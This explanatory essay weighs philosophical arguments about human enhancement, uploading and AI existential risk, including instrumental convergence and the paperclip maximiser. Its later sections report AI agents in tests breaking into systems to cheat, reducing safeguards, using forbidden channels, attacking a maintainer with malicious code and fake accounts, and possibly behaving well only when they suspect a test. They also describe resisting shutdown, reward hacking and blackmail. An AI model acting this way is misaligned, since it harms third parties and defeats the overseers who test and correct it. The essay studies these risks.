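Someone who has to decide can't wait for philosophers to agree. Agar treats the decision as a wager, with Kurzweil betting that computers can think and the philosopher John Searle betting that they can't:

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| **You decline** | You live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same enhancements |
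| **You upload, and the procedure destroys your brain** | You live, with far greater powers | You are dead |

Agar thinks that even a 20% chance that Searle is right makes uploading irrational. Simple arithmetic shows what this requires. Let the life you would have if you declined be worth 1, death 0, and a successful upload V. If p is the chance of success, uploading has the higher expected value when

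p × V > 1

If p is 80%, V must exceed 1.25, which means the uploaded life must be more than 25% better than the alternative. That seems like a low requirement for a mind that thinks a million times faster.

Agar gives reasons to think it isn't. The alternative should be very good, since he expects medicine to offer extremely long and healthy lives before uploading works. He also thinks value rises much more slowly than power. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although each is worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, a biological brain with some help could satisfy most people's wishes to stay healthy, learn languages and play better bridge. Few present desires require a mind the size of a galaxy. But a cosmologist who longs to understand the universe might reasonably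 give V a much higher value than a bridge player would.

The table also leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but isn't you, which would be as bad for you as an upload that isn't conscious. If you thought the upload had an 80% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a 70% chance of being you, p would fall to 56%, and V would have to be almost 1.8.

Someone about to die of an untreatable disease has almost nothing to lose by uploading, so even a small chance of survival may be worth taking, as Agar accepts. *killed by bad philosophy* goes further and imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents refused to preserve their brains for uploading. That reproach is fair if the self is the pattern of connections in a brain, but the case of BioDave casts doubt on that.

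### Would people keep what they care about?

Most enhancements would leave the brain in place, which makes the person's survival less doubtful. Bostrom says that if a scientist were going to switch off his ageing overnight, he might worry that the treatment would fail, but not that he would cease to exist if it worked. Changes to the mind are harder to judge. He thinks a person most clearly survives them if they come gradually, if the person chooses each step, and if they add abilities without removing old ones. It also helps if the person keeps their memories, relationships and many basic desires. But a change can fail to meet some of these conditions and still be good for the person. Nobody thinks it is bad for a baby to grow up, even though babies don't choose to and adults lose some childhood abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent.

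Agar's objection in *Humanity's End* is that people could survive enhancement and still lose what made their lives good. He calls his view species-relativism. It holds that experiences which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) fills in the steps:

1. People should promote or honour their values.
2. What one species rightly values may lack value for another.
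3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. It may therefore create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. People should therefore not pursue it.

The conclusion is firmer than the steps that lead to it, which are only claims about what "may" happen. Agar closes the gap with the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid an action that might have a particularly bad result, even if that result is unlikely. But he would need to specify how bad and how likely the result has to be. Otherwise, the same principle could support pursuing enhancement, since ageing is certain to kill those who don't.

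Step 3 is also doubtful. Agar defines a species by who can breed with whom, and Blackford points out that a person who had stopped ageing could still have children with someone who hadn't, so they would still be human by that definition. Humans also may not value staying human, since resenting human limits could be a human trait.

Blackford thinks most of Agar's case depends on another idea, the transformative change, which alters the standards by which people judge it. Someone who undergoes such a change may be delighted afterwards, but their delight is weak evidence that it was good for them, because the change helped to produce it. Agar suspects that most parents would find the prospect of soon no longer caring about protecting their children as chilling as the prospect of soon being unable to protect them. Enhancement might give a father the power to protect his daughter from anything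 but take away his wish to do so. He might be content with the result, even though it would be a disaster by the standards he has now.

Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, replies that posthuman values may already be ours. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking as clearly as possible. A child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, but it may still turn out to be one of the best things in that child's life. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses posthuman music because no human could enjoy it. But it doesn't make the father's indifference acceptable, since a loving parent who thought clearly would hardly want to stop loving. Bostrom's own conditions would also count against such a change, because they call for relationships and basic desires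 to last. The disagreement is over whether a vastly larger mind would keep them, and there are no such minds to study.

There is better evidence about longer lives. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said living that long would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid alcohol and stress. He suspects that people give the socially approved answer when the question sounds idle and a more honest one when it sounds practical. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom also observes that gifted musicians seem keener than other people to become more musical, though he concedes that they may be gifted partly because they were keen to begin with.

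The first people to make very large changes to their minds would have no one to ask what the result is like. A medical student, by contrast, can watch doctors at work and get some idea of what she will become. Blackford compares the first radically enhanced people to a young traveller who sets off to find herself without knowing where she will end up. He therefore recommends moderate steps, with time to assess the results of each one.

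This would reduce the risk of a sudden disaster, but small steps can still add up to a very large change, as they did for Dave. If people judge each step by the values the last one left them with, they could approve every step and arrive somewhere their original selves would have refused to go. They would be safer if they also checked each step against a record of what they cared about at the start.

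### Would enhancement take away human dignity?

The bioethicist Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama fear a loss that enhanced people might never notice. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes and answers both.

Kass argues that humans, like cockroaches, have a nature of their own, and that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. Citing *Brave New World* as part of his evidence, he predicts that complete technical control over human nature would bring mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and souls without love or longing, until triumphant man becomes "a contented cow". Bostrom answers that human nature also includes dementia, cruelty and a readiness to commit genocide, so being natural doesn't make something good. He adds that the people in Huxley's novel are not posthuman, and that their rulers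 have deliberately stunted most of them. The novel is therefore a warning about who controls the technology and for what purpose, rather than about people having too much ability.

Fukuyama thinks that equal rights depend on an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that gives every human a special moral status. His political concern is that if some people became much more capable than others, the idea of equal dignity might collapse.

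Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, which entitles everyone to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character, which some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why posthumans couldn't have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it from anyone else. People of very unequal strength and intelligence also live together in those societies, and the tallest 90% of the population don't gang up on the shortest 10%, though they could.

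The comparison with height works for modest differences but less well for a gap that keeps growing. Agar thinks a stable agreement is unlikely between people whose powers stay the same and uploads whose powers grow exponentially. But this danger falls mainly on those who remain unenhanced, so it gives no one a selfish reason to refuse enhancement.

### Who would decide what people become?

Bostrom's defence relies on people choosing for themselves and, within limits, for their children. The writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943, argued that the power to remake human nature would end up in very few hands. His argument has five steps:

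1. What people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. LitCharts' *The Abolition of Man* lists his examples: the aeroplane, the radio and contraception.
2. The same holds between generations. Each one shapes the next, and also resists what the last one tried to make of it.
3. Suppose one generation gains full control over heredity and upbringing. Everyone born later will be what that generation chose, so they will have less power over themselves, however good their machines are. Within the ruling generation, a few hundred "Conditioners" will make the choices.
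4. Earlier teachers obeyed the same morality that they taught. The Conditioners decide what morality people will have, so they can't use morality to guide the decision. They are left with whatever impulses they happen to feel.
5. Those impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity's final victory over nature therefore hands humanity over to nature.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar argument, fearing that the living would be in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replies that later generations will have better technology than their ancestors, so they can make themselves less intelligent or die sooner if they prefer.

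This reply is strong for changes to abilities, because greater intelligence or self-control also makes it easier for people to question what their ancestors did to them. But it fails for changes to desires. Lewis's Conditioners choose what later people will want, and people designed to be content with their condition would have the means to change it but no wish to. How much power a change gives ancestors over their descendants therefore depends on what it alters, so a gene for better memory leaves its owner freer than a gene for obedience does.

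Step 3 also assumes that a small group does the choosing. If millions of parents chose different traits for their children, no single plan would bind future generations. Lewis noted that past attempts at control had mostly failed, and he credited real mothers and real children for this. The philosopher John Locke, for example, wanted children to wear leaky shoes and have no taste for poetry. If many families chose freely, some of that healthy disobedience would survive, though fashion or law might still push them all toward the same choices.

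Step 4 is the most disputed. Lewis thought that only an objective moral law could give the Conditioners a reason to be kind. Blackford doubts that any values have such authority, and thinks people can only act on the values they already have. A woman who loves her grandchildren doesn't need proof that love is objectively good before she decides to leave them free. Lewis would reply that she is kind only by luck. But even if she is kind, the danger in the first three steps remains, because a kind generation can still make a mistake that its descendants are unable to regret.

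The same problem can arise within one life. A man who redesigns his own motives acts as the Conditioner of his older self, who has to live with motives he never chose.

### Would there be anything left to do?

Even if people survive, keep their values and choose freely, they might still have nothing useful to do. In 2008, Bostrom responded to this worry by arguing that posthumans who found old challenges too easy could take on harder ones. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* considers a world where machines have already dealt with those harder challenges too.

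He distinguishes two degrees of uselessness. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still keep busy exercising, studying, cooking and looking after their families. In deep redundancy, even those efforts lose their practical point. A pill keeps you fit without exercise, and a direct change to your brain teaches you French without lessons. At the extreme, the world is "plastic", meaning that people can easily have any arrangement of things that physics allows, unless somebody else prevents it. They can reshape their own minds just as easily.

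In shallow redundancy, parents lose their jobs and gain time with their daughter, which many would welcome. In deep redundancy, a robot also soothes her faster than they can, teaches her better and never loses its temper. If her parents want her to be happy and well educated, the most effective thing they can do may be to let the robot raise her.

Bostrom offers five defences against the emptiness this threatens. Applied to the parents, they look like this:

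| Defence | What it means | For the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic valence | Life feels good | They delight in their daughter |
| Experience texture | The pleasure comes with rich awareness of something worthwhile | They notice how she is learning to joke, and understand what they see |
| Autotelic activity | People do things for their own sake | They play with her because they enjoy playing |
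| Artificial purpose | People adopt a goal in order to have something to strive for, as in a game | They build a tree house together and ban robots from helping |
| Sociocultural entanglement | Relationships and traditions create tasks that only a particular person can do | She wants her father to read the story, and he wants to teach her his grandmother's songs |

The defences differ in strength. A plastic world could supply any amount of pleasure, but so could a drug given to someone lying alone in a dark room. Rich experience is a stronger defence, though a person could have it as a mere spectator. Play and games add activity, but players may feel that nothing would be lost if they stopped. The last defence supports the parents best, because a robot can read the girl's story more expressively but can't be her father reading it. People could, in principle, alter the girl so that she no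 longer minded who read to her, but parents who love her would have a reason to refuse.

Even this defence covers only part of a very long life. Someone who lived for a thousand years and spent fifty of them raising children would have 950 to fill with other things. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that no one could fill so much time. In a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality, he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

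Williams thought Elina's problem was a general one. People have reason to go on living because they want things, such as to finish a book or see a friend again, and what they want depends on their character. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a person like her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, it is unclear why she should care now about the life of someone so different from her.

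Blackford reports several replies. Martha Nussbaum suggests that the fear of boredom may reflect Williams's own temperament. Richard Momeyer argues that the world is too large and varied to run out of new experiences, and that many pleasures bear repeating. A person who has eaten thousands of dinners still looks forward to the next one. Agar also doubts that boredom is inevitable, but he fears that people who could live for a thousand years might become so terrified of accidents that they would hardly dare to leave the house. Blackford finds this fear as speculative as the fear of boredom.

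These replies work better for the unchanging Elina than for the changing one. Bostrom's comparison with childhood is more useful for the changing Elina. Adults remember almost nothing of being two and share few of a toddler's aims, but growing up was still good for the toddler. He grants that a very long life would need continued mental growth, or it would become static and repetitive. If each century grows out of the one before, a woman of 900 might be related to her forty-year-old self as an adult is to the small child she once was.

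If technology let an enhanced person reshape her mind at will, she could also switch off boredom. She would still have to decide what deserved her interest, and she could make herself find counting blades of grass as absorbing as friendship. Unless she kept some of her existing values, she would have no fixed standard for choosing new ones, like the Conditioners C. S. Lewis described.

Williams's argument is strongest against a life that can't end. Bostrom points out that people able to stay healthy for centuries could still choose to stop living. Elina had 300 extra years and could refuse the next dose. If she enjoyed the first hundred, the elixir may still have been worth taking.

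## Why could a superintelligence without malice harm or abolish humanity?

Every hopeful vision so far relies on machines that help people or at least leave them alone. A superintelligence might do neither, even if it hated no one. When engineers dam a river, the reservoir drowns the voles in the valley. The engineers have nothing against voles, but they want the water and don't care enough about voles to build the dam somewhere else. People who fear AI have long argued that it could kill everyone in much the same way, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

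### The argument

The modern argument comes mainly from two papers, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by Bostrom. With some gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Somebody builds a superintelligence whose final goals give people little or no weight.
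3. Whatever its goals are, it will probably achieve more of them if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means.
4. People use resources that it could use, and they can interfere with it.
5. It is capable enough to take the resources and prevent the interference.
6. It therefore has a reason to do both, and nothing in its goals gives it a strong reason to hold back. People may die or lose control of their future, although it doesn't hate them.

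Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* points out that Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly here, to mean roughly skill at finding means to an end. In that sense, the orthogonality thesis is plausible. The same route-planning program can help an ambulance driver or a bank robber, and a better program helps both more. Even if a truly intelligent mind would discover what is morally right, as some people argue, it would also have to care. A good con artist, for example, understands very well what the victim would prefer but doesn't care.

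The orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible, so it doesn't establish which goals real machines will have. The argument therefore needs its second step, which is about what developers will build.

Omohundro illustrates instrumental convergence with a chess-playing robot. He argues that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Its only goal is to win chess games, but it can't win while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more.

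Almost any goal would do in place of chess. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep one painting from fading:

| Means | How it protects the painting | What it could cost people |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | Nobody else guards the painting as well | They can't turn the AI off |
| Keeping the same goal | An AI with a different goal might neglect the painting | They can't correct a mistake in the goal |
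| Becoming more intelligent | It can invent better chemistry and foresee more threats | They understand less and less of what it is doing |
| Gaining resources | Spare power, flood defences and guards all reduce the risk | They lose land, energy and materials |

The AI can always do more towards even this modest goal, because it can never be completely sure that the painting is safe. Once it has cut the yearly risk of damage from one in a thousand to one in a million, it can still try for one in a billion. If it cares about nothing else, even the smallest improvement is worth any amount of harm to people. Designers could avoid this by building an AI that stops when the painting is safe enough, provided they know how to give it that limit and make it last.

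### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it runs a factory well, and its owners are delighted. As it becomes more capable, it finds ways to make paperclips out of sand, water and air. It foresees that people would stop it if they knew its plans, so it hides them until people can no longer stop it. It then turns the whole Earth, including its owners, into paperclips and moves on to the rest of the universe.

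In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) retells and rejects this story and a variant by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. In the variant, the designers want an AI to make people happy, and the AI measures happiness by counting smiling faces. The easiest way to get a high count is to fill the universe with microscopic smileys.

Both stories show that a harmless or even kind goal doesn't protect people if it leaves out most of what they care about. They also show that it isn't enough for a superintelligence to understand people. It would know that the factory's owners didn't want to be turned into paperclips, but it would use that knowledge only to predict when they might try to switch it off.

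Neither story gives a reason to think anyone will build such a machine. No company is trying to create an AI that cares only about paperclips, and today's chatbots pursue very different aims depending on what their users ask for. The more realistic worry is that developers will try to give an AI good goals and get them slightly wrong. Researchers already see a mild form of this called reward hacking, in which an AI in training finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Heylighen compares it to researchers splitting one result into several papers because their universities judge them by how many they publish. Some philosophers fear that even a small omission from an AI's goals could ruin almost everything else, a problem known as the fragility of value.

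### People as a means to an end

A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to kill its owners at first, because it would need them to pay the electricity bill and order more wire. But they would have only instrumental value to it, so it would stop keeping them alive once they were no longer the most efficient way to get something it needed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending of this kind, which the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A superintelligence that seems aligned cures most diseases and ends poverty, while its factories and solar panels spread around the places where people live. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining people too much of an impediment and kills them with biological weapons. An AI that only wanted people's trust would have had as much reason to provide the cures as one that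 cared about people, so years of good treatment would be weak evidence that an AI valued people for their own sake.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock is more cheerful about humans being useful to AI. People already work late into the night to build server farms, mine rare earths and manufacture chips, and they are now letting AI control their weapons. Stock asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of such cheap and willing servants.

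A superintelligence that cared only about getting work done would need a very good reason to keep growing food for people instead of using the land for solar panels. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and food from that much land keeps one human body running at about 100 watts. Solar panels on the same land could supply something like 30,000 watts on average, even if half the ground stayed empty.

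This has already happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors had become cheaper, not because farmers had turned against horses. People kept many of the remaining horses because they enjoyed riding them or were fond of them.

Trade might not protect people from a superintelligence, even though it can benefit both sides when one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 chips or write 1,000 reports in an hour, while a person can make one chip or write ten reports. The machine gives up one chip for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. Both would gain if the machine bought its reports from the person at half a chip each. But the person's earnings still might not cover the rent, and this reasoning assumes that the machine can't simply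 take the person's land.

Stock doesn't expect a superintelligence to exterminate humanity, but he sketches how one could. Over a hundred years, people and machines build robots that can do everything humans do, so people are no longer the AI's cheapest servants. People also come to depend on AI for food, transport and power, and the world goes dark when the AI one day turns itself off.

### Would it spare a little sunlight?

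Even an agent with no use for people might let them live if doing so took almost no resources. Stock makes this point too, arguing that people need little energy and that machines do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet.

Sunlight gives a way to put a number on the cost. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. Earth's radius R is 6,371 km, and its distance d from the Sun is about 149.6 million km. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere of radius d, and Earth blocks a disc of radius R. Earth's share of the Sun's output is therefore

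πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the energy the Sun gives off, so the Sun emits as much energy in a seventieth of a second as Earth receives from it in a year.

If sparing Earth meant giving up only the sunlight that reaches it, about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, an AI would spare Earth as long as it valued doing so more than that sunlight. Christiano argued in online discussions in 2023 that very slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them. Humans care at least a little about many weaker creatures, and an AI that learned from human writing might well do the same.

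Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, but Arnault wouldn't send you $77 just because you pointed out that he would never miss it. Likewise, an agent that always has a use for more energy would want the last billionth as well. Yudkowsky also doubts that a superintelligence would be easy-going enough to give up even a little energy, because companies train AI to keep working on hard problems until it solves them.

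The comparison shows that having to give up little isn't in itself a reason to help. But Christiano was also relying on the AI having some concern for people. Most billionaires would happily pay $77 to save a stranger drowning in front of them. The argument depends on whether the AI cares about people slightly or not at all, and we can't infer that from the size of the Sun. Training on human writing makes some concern more likely than it would be in a mind built from nothing, but doesn't guarantee it.

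Sparing humanity would also mean giving up more than sunlight. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a superintelligence might want its metal and stone. If it started out on Earth, it could use the mines, factories and power stations here long before it had any in space. People might also build a rival superintelligence if it left them alone. It could handle these problems by monitoring people and getting most of its materials elsewhere, but that would require more than one part in two billion of its concern.

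Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, worries instead that an AI's slight concern might be for something other than people as they are. It might care about satisfying preferences, for example, and find it more efficient to replace people with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Similarly, people love dogs and have bred some of them into shapes that make it hard to breathe. An AI that was fond of humans in the same way might keep beings it called human that nobody alive today would want to become.

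### Does intelligence bring power?

In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs rather than the search for truth. He also repeated his claim that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser. The two have been arguing in print since.

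Pinker first argues that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different tests. He adds that Pinker was sceptical in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. GPT-4 could, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. To counter the claim that nothing can be more intelligent overall, Alexander borrows a joke from a 2017 paper on why machines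 can never be larger than humans. Some people are tall and others are wide, so "larger" has no exact meaning, but a cruise ship is still larger than a person.

Alexander's argument is stronger. A superintelligence doesn't have to be omniscient to be dangerous, just as a poacher doesn't need to know everything about elephants to kill one. But Pinker's point about experiments still matters, because having to test its plans in the real world slows a machine down and gives people more time to notice them.

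It is less clear that a more intelligent machine would also be more powerful. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects to Bostrom's 2015 comparison, which said that the fate of humans could come to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas depends on humans. The comparison vividly depicts helplessness, but it doesn't explain which abilities would let software overpower people who resist it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* adds that physicists don't run the world. Presidents are powerful mostly because millions of people accept their authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although a country full of people like him built an empire.

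The example of Britain also suggests how machines could become powerful. One reader replied that an AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. A million copies working together would be more like Britain than like Trevithick. People may also give machines authority without resisting, as Stock's list of what people already do for AI suggests. If so, machines could gain power by competing with human firms and institutions, and no single machine would have to outwit everyone.

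### Would a machine want anything?

Pinker has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In his view, evolution put the two together in humans because our ancestors competed for status and mates, but engineers can build intelligence without that urge. He made the same argument in his letter to Alexander, according to *哈佛大学心理学家* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

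Pinker's argument works well against films in which robots rise up out of resentment, but Omohundro's chess robot has no urge to dominate. It resists being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. To answer Omohundro, Pinker would have to show that capable machines won't pursue goals this persistently, or that concern for people will be a strong enough part of their goals to restrain them.

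Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, tries to show the first of these. Living things die unless they keep repairing and feeding themselves, and natural selection has given them a strong drive to do so. A language model has no such drive. It is active only while processing an input, and its goals come from its users. Heylighen concludes that it has no reason of its own to survive, compete or take over.

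But an AI may cause harm just by pursuing a goal that a user gave it. Heylighen describes a user who is about to lose his job and asks an AI for help. The AI searches for incriminating information about the user's boss and considers blackmail. It has nothing to gain and nothing against the boss, but blackmail would serve the user's goal. Heylighen thinks developers can train models not to do such things. He may be right, but safety would then depend on the quality of the training rather than on the AI's lack of a survival instinct.

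The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on machines really wanting things. They say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is between you and your dictionary. The essay replies that whether a machine has real wants matters for predicting what it will do. That doesn't seem true in chess, where you can predict that Stockfish will protect its king without deciding whether it feels anything. Consciousness might matter more outside a game, if a conscious mind could come to question its goals or sympathise with people. But that would be one more way for a machine to turn out kind, and an unconscious machine could still do harm.

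### Would an intelligent machine pursue a single goal?

Heylighen's most original objection is that a paperclip maximiser couldn't be very intelligent. His argument begins with what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that no mind can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. In chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think about people, hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and sunspots, and then about how its solutions affected one another. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would get more rust.

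Living things cope because they have many values, which direct their attention to what matters. Heylighen thinks language models do something similar. They learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and since most of what people write respects ordinary morality, they pick up human values. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. On this view, the orthogonality thesis fails for language models because they learn values and knowledge together.

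Chess computers undermine the first half of this argument. They can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, but they play extremely well because they learn which moves are worth considering, and their only goal is to win. A machine therefore needs to judge what is relevant, but it can learn to do so without any sense of what is good. A paperclip maximiser also doesn't have to remove every obstacle, just as a farmer can clear a forest without first listing everything that could go wrong with the harvest.

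The second half is more convincing. A system that learned from billions of human documents is much less likely to treat people as raw material than a bare calculating machine with a production target. But after training models to imitate human writing, developers reward them for completing tasks, and a model can learn to take steps that work even if a decent person wouldn't take them. Heylighen himself warns that the harder designers push a system to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes.

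The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) made a related objection in *Superintelligence*. He accepts that machines could become as far superior to Einstein as Einstein is to a mouse, but he thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky mistake a danger of one design, the reward-maximiser, for a danger of AI in general. He prefers a theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself and its aims as it interacts with a changing world.

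Today's models fall somewhere between the two. Developers train them partly by reward, but that doesn't make reward their goal. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception. The same example should worry anyone who finds open-ended minds reassuring, because a mind that can outgrow its original aims might also outgrow kindness.

### How many goals lead to a struggle for power?

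Goertzel also complains that writers on superintelligence show that a terrible outcome is possible and then talk as if they had shown it is likely. Pinker similarly says, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that the people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another.

The argument for harm without malice has five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. Alexander has put the risk that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so he could accept that every premise is somewhat doubtful. The chance of disaster could also be higher than the chance that this argument is right, because disaster could happen in other ways.

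Instrumental convergence is the premise that philosophers and mathematicians have tested most carefully. The simplest argument for it imagines an agent choosing between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off, and the other lets the agent choose among three others. If you rank the four outcomes at random, the agent's favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proved a much more general result, that in many environments most possible goals make it best to keep options open. Switching the agent off usually closes those options.

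In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. It would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. But Gallow found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. An agent with random desires might, for example, want a world in which it doesn't exist. Gallow thinks these results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

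Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, took a middle position in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). Tarsney found some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thought it often wouldn't help much in predicting what an agent will do. You can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless you already know what it wants. Moving to the capital, for example, might help a politician but not a hermit. However, the prediction that an agent will seek power becomes more reliable when it has a good chance of getting almost complete power, because then it could have nearly anything it wanted. This is worrying because a superintelligence could have such a chance.

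None of this work shows what goals real AI systems will have, since nobody chooses those goals at random. Developers try to train systems to be helpful and to accept correction. If they succeed, the statistics of random goals won't matter much, but nobody knows how a system's goals would compare with random ones if the training failed in ways developers couldn't detect.

### What AI agents have done in tests

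Tests can show whether AI agents already do harm just to complete a task. In one of the clearest cases, from a 2026 security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No human told them to, and they did it only to cheat on the test, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). OpenAI reported that the agents had reduced safeguards and had also communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use. Singal adds that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

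The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A model from Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. It had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some of the safety filters, so the test doesn't show how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

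An obvious explanation is that the model thought it was all a simulation. The same thing may have happened in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated. In those, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and the connection was real.

In an investigation published in October, AISI tested whether this explanation applied to its own incident. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

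This result is a problem for Heylighen's view that language models learn knowledge and values together, because the model could recognise the harm but recognising it didn't reliably stop the attack. The result also fits the argument for harm without malice better than any story about paperclips does, because the maintainer was simply an obstacle to finishing the model's task. But the attacks are far from establishing the full argument, since people had set the task and nothing in the result shows that the model had a lasting goal of its own or would resist being switched off.

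Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and their outputs more often described the situation as a test. Better training may have made them more careful about other people, or they may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. We can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone, and a superintelligence indifferent to people would also have good reason to behave well in a test.

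## Could competition remove what people value even if no one wants that?

A superintelligence that cared about the wrong things could ruin the future by itself. Competition could also ruin it, even if every person and machine started out with good values. Suppose two bakers on the same street both close on Sundays. One starts opening on Sundays and takes some of the other's customers, so the other opens too. Soon both work seven days a week and sell no more bread than before. Neither wanted this, but a baker who went back to closing on Sundays alone would lose customers to the other.

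In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks what would happen if pressure of this kind acted on minds themselves for a long time. The paper describes in more detail the "whimper" from his earlier list of existential risks, in which a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything people value. Bostrom thinks nobody has good grounds for ruling this outcome out, though he doesn't predict it.

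### The Panglossian view

Many people assume that biological, cultural and technological evolution will keep moving in a good direction because it has so far. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. The record is impressive. Single cells gave rise to animals with minds, and in the past few centuries people have become far healthier, richer and better informed.

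Bostrom's first objection is that we would see a record like this even if success were very rare. Suppose life begins on a million planets. On an optimistic theory, it goes on to produce intelligent observers on 900,000 of them. On a pessimistic theory, it does so on only 1,000 and dies out early on the rest. Either way, all the observers look back on an unbroken run of success, because there is nobody on the failed planets to notice the failure. This observation selection effect means we can't tell from the run of success which theory is right.

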